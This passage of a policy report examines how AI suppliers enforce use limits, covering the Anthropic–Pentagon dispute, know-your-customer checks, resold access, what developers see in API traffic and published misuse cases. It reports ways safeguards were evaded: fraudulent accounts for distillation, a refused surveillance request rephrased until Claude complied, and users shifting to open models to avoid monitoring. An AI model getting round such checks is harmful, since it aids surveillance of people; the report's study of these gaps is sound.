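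These files broke the terms of the sites that hosted them. Unlike Meta, which could not recall a file from a Chinese military laboratory, the sites could delete the files from their own servers. Most of the variants were on Civitai, which did not apply its terms thoroughly, so the study is stronger evidence against unenforced terms than against terms in general.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

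The most serious test of a supplier's use limits came when a customer refused to accept them. The dispute concerns American law and military work, which the AI Act exempts, but it is the clearest example of how much a contractual limit can restrain a government customer.

Anthropic's models reached the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, largely through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy those platforms had agreed to, which was looser than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically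 or directly see what the Department did with the model. In July 2025, with these limits in place, the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", which would extend to contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Department to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

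The dispute then drew in an integrator, Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies software to the American military. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later appeals ruling at length, gives the Department's version, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation and so made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had tried to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had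 told the Department that he had no objection to it.

A supplier that sells through an integrator often has to ask to find out how its product is being used. In this case the government treated the question as a sign of disloyalty, so other suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. On the day the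 notice arrived, the under secretary negotiating for the Department wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and the company estimated it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The case involved a 2010 procurement statute that addresses the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The Department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, citing a fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing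 Anthropic for criticising it in public. She added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law, a broader 2018 statute. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Department cannot keep using an old one for ever. The majority found no retaliation because, in its view, the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

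Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the statute was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's reading stands, the government has grounds to exclude a supplier that insists on a use limit, even if the supplier states that limit openly.

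On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

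The 2018-law designation remains in force for now. The courts' first, provisional rulings had split in the same way. In April, after those rulings, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported that in practice defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other federal agencies could keep working with Anthropic.

### Should the supplier or the government set the limits?

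The government's case begins with democratic authority, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department, "not a tech company". Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. On this view, the law already contains the limits the public has chosen, and a supplier that adds its own makes policy without a mandate. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by the radio station WFMD, said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

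The government's other argument, reliability, is harder to dismiss. A commander has to know before an operation starts whether a tool will work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty, though Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

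Anthropic's strongest argument rests on its knowledge of the product. Amodei told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a manufacturer that knows its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task. On surveillance, the company argues that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee, so a use can be lawful only because the law is out of date. This is a political judgement rather than a technical one, so the complaint about unelected executives has more force against it. Even so, Anthropic did not try to impose the judgement on a customer with no alternative, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

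The two positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. A supplier can refuse to sell for a particular use, and a government that rejects those terms can buy elsewhere. The serious disagreement is over what more the government may do to the supplier.

A supplier's right to refuse does little to protect people if a rival accepts the work, so a use limit that depends on suppliers lasts only while every capable supplier keeps it. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI's usage policies now rule out mass domestic surveillance and require human judgement over the use of force, but the company decides case by case which national security uses to approve, and it can also change those policies.

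The democratic objection doesn't apply where a legislature has banned the use itself. A developer that refuses to help a European employer read its employees' emotions is applying a rule that elected representatives made. The objection does apply where a policy goes further than the law. Article 5 lets the police use live facial recognition to search for an abducted child, under strict conditions, because lawmakers decided that the search justified the intrusion. OpenAI's policy forbids live biometric identification in public and makes no exception for such searches, so a police force that met every condition in the Act would still need OpenAI's permission or another supplier.

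## Know-your-customer checks

The sceptic puts identity checks in the same class as contracts and licences, on the grounds that none of them stops a customer who intends to break the rule. Whether that is true depends on what the supplier checks. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where governments require them to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. They can cover three things:

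- who the customer is, such as a person's legal name or a company's registration;
- who owns or controls it;
- what it will do with the service.

Article 5 bans practices, so a supplier can tell that a customer is about to break it only by checking how the customer will use the model. Identity and ownership checks help indirectly. An authority must be able to find an operator to fine it, and a supplier that doesn't know who owns a new company may readmit people whose previous company's account it closed.

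### Where a supplier can check

A cloud company that rents out machines for training and running models knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but ordinarily does not look at what the software does. A model developer that sells API access can ask an integrator about its product but has no contact with the integrator's customers. The integrator usually knows most about the use because it has to connect its tool to the customer's phone system and staff records.

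In the call-centre example, however, the integrator itself sells the banned tool, so its checks on the employer would protect nobody. An integrator's checks matter more when its software is configurable and also has lawful uses.

The AI Act does not explicitly require any of these companies to run a KYC check. Existing schemes come from American and Chinese policy and from developers themselves.

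### The American proposals for cloud companies

The early proposals focused on computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government should know who rents enough chips to build the most advanced models, and be able to make cloud companies report or refuse high-risk customers. They accepted that this would miss many models that malicious people build or use, arguing that covering every model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. Heim and other colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposed that computing providers secure models, keep records, verify what customers do, and help enforce rules.

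On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to run customer identification programmes, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes two main duties: verifying the identity of foreign customers and reporting large AI training runs. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the duties would also have covered foreign resellers. The proposed rule extended to a customer's "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately control a company or hold a large share of it.

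The reporting duty depended on what the cloud company knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer from wilful blindness. The European Commission's Guidelines have no equivalent for Article 5, so a provider subject to Article 5 has some reason not to look for misuse. The industry group i2Coalition wanted a lighter duty, arguing in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that cloud companies should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would replace a check on use with the customer's own statement.

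The proposal seems never to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, on which the reporting duty rested.

Congress has since taken up a related bill, the Remote Access Security Act. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but do not clearly cover renting them out over the internet, and the bill would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In June the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argued that closing the rental gap would require KYC checks by cloud companies. The law firm Freshfields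 thinks the bill has a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS, criticises the Senate text for defining cloud services too narrowly.

None of this would affect the call-centre tool. A European employer that rented American servers would appear in the records as a foreign customer with nothing suspicious about it, and its tool would not need a large training run.

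### A nationality test in June 2026

The Commerce Department briefly restricted access to two models, which showed how little a developer may know about its users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order followed concerns that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

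Two weeks later the Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on one of the models, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the Department ended the order on 30 June. The order's legal basis was doubtful, since the Department had long held that using software remotely was not an export, but Anthropic's difficulty was practical. A banned use is harder to check than nationality, which appears in every passport, because no document shows whether a customer's software reads employees' emotions.

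### What developers check

Anthropic had started asking some users for identification two months earlier. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user shows a physical government photo ID to an outside company, Persona, and sometimes takes a live selfie. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who the person is. A spokesperson quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) said the check applied to a small number of cases of potentially fraudulent or abusive behaviour.

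Anthropic's ID verification policy covers personal accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A blog post, *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), adds that the policy excludes corporate and API customers. If so, it would not cover the integrator in the call-centre example, which would be an API customer.

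OpenAI announced government ID checks in April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. It went further in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security researchers, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it added more levels of verification in April. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

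The current version of the programme, Daybreak, comes closest to a check on use. Approved customers get models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation and the defensive work they want to do, and it weighs their identity, the risks and the intended use. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

Approved customers may not resell Daybreak, build it into a product or use it to serve anyone outside their organisation. This restriction makes the check on use workable, because when a bank's security team wants to test the bank's own systems, its identity largely explains its purpose. An integrator builds things for other people, so its identity reveals little about what those people will do. OpenAI keeps integrators out of Daybreak's ordinary tiers and directs them to a separate partner programme. An ordinary API business could not run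 on those terms, because most API customers build products for other people.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover AI-generated text, speech and images. Providers must verify users' identities, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity card number or a company's registration code, before letting them publish anything. A draft of China's 2023 measures on generative AI would also have required users to provide real identity information. The final version dropped that requirement, but providers must still act against users who break the law with the service by warning them, restricting or ending their access, and reporting them.

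| Scheme | Identity | Ownership | Use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal | Foreign customers | Yes | Only large training runs | Apparently never finalised |
| Anthropic's ID check | Some personal accounts | No | No | In operation |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | All applicants | Not stated | Yes, for security work | In operation |
| China's real-name rule | Users who publish | No | No | In force |

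### Fake accounts and resold access

A sign-up check is only useful if the person who passes it is the one who uses the service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, got around its refusal to sell to Chinese firms. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and trained their own models on the answers. Much of the access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic closed.

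Anthropic competes with these companies and favours export controls against China, so it has an interest in the story. Still, the story is an admission that Anthropic's own checks failed on a large scale. Anthropic identified the companies from technical traces such as network addresses and request metadata, which come from monitoring customers after they are admitted. It has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which the fraudsters had exploited most.

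Smaller resellers serve the general public. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes one called Poison Claude, which sold access to Anthropic's models for 5% to 15% of the official price by collecting Amazon cloud accounts that came with free credit. It took payment in cryptocurrency, and an error by its operators revealed 881 users. Okta recommends stronger login technology as the remedy, but it has a commercial interest in this because it sells sign-up and login software. The example also shows that a developer's checks cover only the accounts it opens itself, and these accounts were with Amazon.

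In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how common unofficial resellers of language model access are among researchers. In papers from two 2024 AI conferences, they found 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 of which used an unofficial reseller. By following the resellers' addresses, they identified 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17. They also tested 24 models sold by three resellers, and 11 failed a test of whether they were the model advertised.

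Many of these users were probably academics with ordinary purposes, since most worked in places where official access is restricted, such as China. Criminals use the same market. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre listed illegal API resellers and cheap open models among the reasons attacks had become cheaper.

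Resale matters less for the call-centre tool because the integrator can buy access openly. An anonymous reseller can read all the traffic, including employees' voices, and may vanish, as four of the 17 services had. Using one would be a considerable risk for a company with paying customers in the EU.

### What checks have achieved in banking and export control

Banks and related firms have far more experience of KYC, and their results are mixed at best. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. They posed as clients who ranged from harmless to obviously suspicious. International standards already called for identity checks, but 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. These firms are middlemen that earn money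 by accepting clients, much like AI resellers and some integrators.

Authorities recover a small fraction of what criminals make. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money, probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that the whole system affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and found that compliance cost more than a hundred times what authorities recovered. These figures leave out crimes that the checks deterred, which nobody has measured well. Recovery is this low even though banks have had decades of practice, face large fines, and see every payment their customers make.

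Export controls come closer to checking use. Sellers of sensitive equipment often have to obtain a statement from the buyer about how it will be used, and officials sometimes visit afterwards. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2004 that, over three years, the Commerce Department had approved 7,680 licences for exports to "countries of concern" and completed visits for 428 of them, less than 6%. Officials often did not check whether buyers had kept to the conditions of the licence, and some buyers did not know what the conditions were.

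Smugglers have also evaded recent controls on AI chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A call-centre dashboard is harder to find than a chip, which an inspector can physically count. Unlike a chip seller, though, the supplier of a hosted model can switch off the service.

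### Two customers at the counter

Suppose the developer in the call-centre example runs a thorough identity check. The integrator is a registered company with named directors, a business bank account and a website. Its owners are not on any blacklist. When asked what it will do with the model, it writes "speech analytics for quality assurance". The answer is vague but not false, and the company passes.

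The developer would learn more by asking whether the product infers emotions, whose voices it analyses, and who will see the results. The answers would provide most of the facts that matter under the Commission's reading of the ban. An integrator that had never heard of Article 5 would probably answer honestly and learn, before anyone used its product, that it was illegal.

A customer that knows its intended use is banned could lie in its written answers to a know-your-customer check, but a false answer would be strong evidence that the breach was intentional. Authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set fines under the AI Act. The lie would also give the developer a simple reason to close the account.

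A customer's honest answer might require the developer to act, though, so a cautious developer may prefer a short form. Answers also go out of date. An employer might open an account to translate its manuals, then a year later upload its staff's calls or ask a coding agent to build the dashboard. Neither would involve a new account application.

An anonymous nudification service is a very different customer because its operator wants to stay unknown. Asking for a passport may be enough to turn the operator away, and the police can learn the name of one who shows a genuine passport. But the main hosted generators already try to block nude images of real people, so the service is likely to run on an open-weight model, and no customer check applies once that model has been downloaded.

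A banned application still needs machines, a web address and a way to take payment. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, studied 85 nudification sites in 2025 and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and 54 used Google's login system. Those companies could ask who was behind the sites. An operator could hide behind a shell company, so checking ownership would matter. Findley and colleagues showed how easily people could once set up such a company without proving who they were.

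### Which prohibitions checks can help with

A customer's identity sometimes reveals the intended use. The ban on live facial recognition covers only law enforcement, so a supplier that learns its customer is a police force knows it has to ask further questions. If a school wants software that reads emotions from faces, the setting already meets part of the test for a ban, and the supplier needs only to find out whether the software will be used on students or staff and whether a medical or safety exception applies. The ban on predicting crime from personality traits mostly concerns police and those who work for them. Texas bans social scoring only by government bodies, so the customer's identity would largely determine whether that ban applies.

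Knowing a company's identity reveals little in the call-centre example, because almost every company has employees and a call centre has both customers and staff on the same recording.

For sexual images, identity checks mainly help to find offenders, and perhaps to deter them. Confirming that the person in a photograph consented would take a separate check on that person. Identity checks are useless against a chatbot that manipulates people by accident, because nobody in the chain intends the harm and the customer could truthfully describe a harmless purpose.

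### Privacy, small firms and open access

Identity checks create a new store of sensitive documents. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about verification companies holding concentrated identity data, and that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026 over similar risks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photographs. China's identity rule helps police trace government critics as well as fraudsters.

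Suppliers can limit the damage by collecting less data. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona instead of copying them to its own systems, and limits how long Persona keeps them. McConvey (2026), in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, reports that California's new child-safety laws extend age checks to AI chatbots. A supplier can in principle confirm that someone is an adult without recording who they are. However, privacy conflicts with traceability here, because such a check would not help an authority find the operator of a nudification site.

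Small firms and individuals are less able than large companies to satisfy reviewers. Individuals can apply for the lower tier of Daybreak, but the higher tier is open only to approved businesses. Strict checks also push people towards resellers, which can read users' prompts and may substitute another model. The researchers in Zhang and colleagues' study turned to resellers because of price and location, and a developer that demands more documents may send more of its lawful users to them.

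The usual approach is to check only customers who want something dangerous. OpenAI leaves its ordinary models open to people who fail its review, and Egan and Heim set a high threshold to limit checks in the same way. This does not work for most of Article 5, because the banned uses need only ordinary abilities. Any threshold high enough to exempt a subtitling company will also exempt a call centre that puts a model to a banned use.

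A developer could instead restrict the reading of emotions from voices by training the model to refuse such requests, and lift the refusal for customers who explain whose voices they will analyse. This would burden companies that lawfully score their customers' moods. But the AI Act already classes emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so companies that build such products will have to document their purpose anyway once the high-risk rules apply.

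## What a model developer can see of the finished application

A developer that hosts its own model receives its customers' requests, which may reveal more than what customers say about themselves in know-your-customer checks. Developers see some parts of a finished application clearly and others not at all, and they often learn most while the customer is still building it. This only partly supports the sceptic's second premise, that the requests don't help because someone else adds the purpose downstream, where the developer cannot see it.

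### What reaches the developer's servers

A hosted model can work only on what the customer sends, so the developer's servers receive the standing instructions, every prompt and every attached file. They also generate the answers. When a model uses tools, such as a database search, the servers handle its requests to those tools and the results that come back. The developer also knows the account holder's name and payment details, the network addresses the account connects from, and the timing and number of its requests.

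The developer's servers do not receive what the customer keeps on its own computers, or any record of what happens to an answer after it is sent. If the model replies "angry", the developer doesn't see the spreadsheet that stores the word, the manager who reads it, the warning letter that follows, or the customer's workplace or classroom.

Many requests look the same whether the purpose is lawful or not. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging exchanges in isolation. A single message can also leave out much of what the user wants. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that about half of the elements of a request appeared only in earlier messages in the commercial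 chat logs it analysed.

### The call-centre tool, seen from the server

If the integrator sends recordings to the developer's API, several facts determine whether the integrator's tool is illegal. The developer can see some of these facts more clearly than others.

| What matters under the ban | What might reveal it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool infers emotions | The prompt asks for a mood or an anger score | Another company's model does the scoring |
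| It uses biometric data | The customer sends audio | Little, since the model needs the voice |
| It scores employees, not customers | The prompt mentions staff, or scores whoever answers the phone | The prompt says "speaker A" |
| The setting is a real workplace | Company greetings, thousands of calls in office hours | Test recordings by actors sound similar |
| The scores go beyond staff training | Usually nothing | The dashboard and personnel records stay with the customer |
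| No medical or safety exception applies | Perhaps the standing instructions | The reason for the monitoring stays with the employer |

A developer can learn the first four facts from an integrator's carelessly written prompt, and the integrator's account provides a company name to look up. If the company's website advertises weekly anger charts, an investigator could establish most of the remaining facts in ten minutes, but would first need a reason to look.

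An employer that uploads calls to an ordinary chatbot may be easier to recognise, because it has to explain the task in plain words. A coding agent's provider could see even more, because the manager tells the agent what the dashboard is for, and the agent may read the column names in the staff database while it writes the code. If the finished script sends the recordings to a different company's speech model, that company receives every call without being told what the dashboard is for, and the agent's provider receives none of them.

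The volume of lawful use makes banned applications harder to detect. Suppose a developer's automated classifier checks ten million recordings a day, of which 100 come from banned tools. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one lawful recording in a thousand, it will flag 90 banned recordings and about 10,000 lawful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Checking whole accounts is more accurate, because a monitoring tool sends the same instruction with thousands of recordings. A manager who submits one recording to a chatbot leaves no such pattern.

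### What narrows the view

Most integrators build their own interface for customers, so the developer sees only one account. That account may carry the traffic of fifty employers, and the developer may not learn any of their names. If the integrator buys the model through a cloud company, as Claude's customers can through Amazon or Google, the developer may see nothing.

Some business customers negotiate zero-retention terms, under which the developer does not keep prompts and answers once the model has replied. Automated filters can still check each request as it passes through, but if someone later reports the integrator, the developer has no record of the integrator's earlier requests.

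Encryption ordinarily doesn't hide requests from the servers running the model, which decrypt them because the model has to work on readable data. If the customer holds the keys to the stored copies, though, the developer can't read them later without the customer's help. Some cloud services also process data inside sealed hardware that the operator cannot inspect. More simply, the integrator can replace each employee's name with a number before sending anything, which is good privacy practice but also removes a clue to what the application does.

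Customers can also divide work between models from different developers, so no single developer sees the whole application. They often do this for ordinary engineering reasons, since one model may transcribe better and another write better. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse its models may use different models at different stages of their work.

For an open-weight model that runs on the customer's own machines, the second premise is simply correct, since the developer sees nothing.

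### What developers have caught

Developers' own reports of misuse are the best public evidence of what they can see. The reports concern spies, propagandists and criminals more than employers, and few of the cases would break Article 5, which doesn't ban social media monitoring or apply to purely national security work. But in several cases, someone assembles a surveillance product from ordinary parts, much as the call-centre integrator does.

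In February 2025, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that the users prompted in Chinese, kept mainland business hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. They were working on a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to their sales pitches, which ChatGPT helped them write, the tool would collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, look for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that embassies and intelligence agents had already received such findings.

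One account used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code mostly named Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 as the model that would do the analysis, and OpenAI found no sign that the tool ran on its own models. OpenAI could not see "whether, how, or where" anyone had deployed the code. So it could learn the application's purpose, which the operators had described in their marketing, but it could not see or stop the application itself.

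Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, and it writes a dossier on any phone number, without requiring a warrant, as the operator requested.

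Anthropic describes what the consultant built but not what first drew its attention to the account. It banned the user, which stopped the design work. The ban did not affect the platform, because it ran on the customer's premises with a local model.

An account ban had more effect when Claude was a working part of the product. In June 2026, Anthropic closed an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, which showed the product's purpose directly. Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had yet used its later stages on real targets. It could also compare the platform with a similar S2T product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described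 in 2023 from a leaked brochure.

The work of building a harmful application can look harmless. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that it associates with the country's security forces. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it helped with many of their surveillance tools, including a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and harvested people's identities. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for the security services but complied when the user rephrased the request, naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly.

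Companies find misuse in several ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists automated detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya. In one of OpenAI's 2025 cases, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

Influence campaigns are easier to trace than private tools because the operators publish the results, whereas a dashboard that only managers see leaves no public trail. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company's investigation of a few AI-written social media posts led it to a much larger Russian operation with a fake "sovereignty" index.

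Criminals assemble applications too. The cases that Anthropic (2025) published in August include a romance-scam bot and a shop for stolen card details, both powered by AI.

These reports show that developers have recognised assembled applications from their own traffic, so the second premise is too strong. How often this happens is not clear from the reports. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but neither company can count the cases it missed, and Anthropic selects its most notable cases for publication. A team looking for foreign intelligence services may also never examine an ordinary company that scores its telephone staff.

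Developers may be losing visibility into how their models are used. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year malicious users would run models locally and this visibility would disappear. He was only partly right, since state agencies were still using hosted models in 2026. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users had switched to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards and bans became too much trouble.

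### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a supplier missing what a customer had built involves cloud services more than models, but the customer used familiar parts: storage, transcription, translation and its own software.

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.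 Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring, after earlier press reports and complaints from its own staff. It hired an outside firm, interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. That May, Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

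The August article contained more precise allegations, and nine days later Microsoft announced a new review directed by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this evidence supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled those storage and AI services. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

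Whether Microsoft knew what the unit was doing is disputed. A dedicated team of its engineers had worked with the unit, and one intelligence source told the reporters that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft replied that it had known nothing about the surveillance of civilians. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that years of reporting on Israel's conduct in the occupied territories had given the company ample reason to check this customer more closely. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that Microsoft had been investigating whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems.

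The evidence Microsoft eventually acted on was in its own records, but it needed outsiders to tell it where to look. Microsoft could see who the customer was and what it was billed for storage. A signals intelligence agency buying a large amount of storage abroad gave it an obvious reason to ask what was being stored.

Cutting off the service probably did not end the surveillance. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. The *Guardian*'s sources named Amazon. Microsoft has since promised closer review before it signs national security contracts and clearer triggers for extra checks. It has also opened an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns.

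That last measure may be the most useful in the call-centre example. The integrator's engineers know what they are building and the supervisors know what the chart is for, so the developer would learn more from a complaint by any of them than from months of traffic.

### How closely a developer may look

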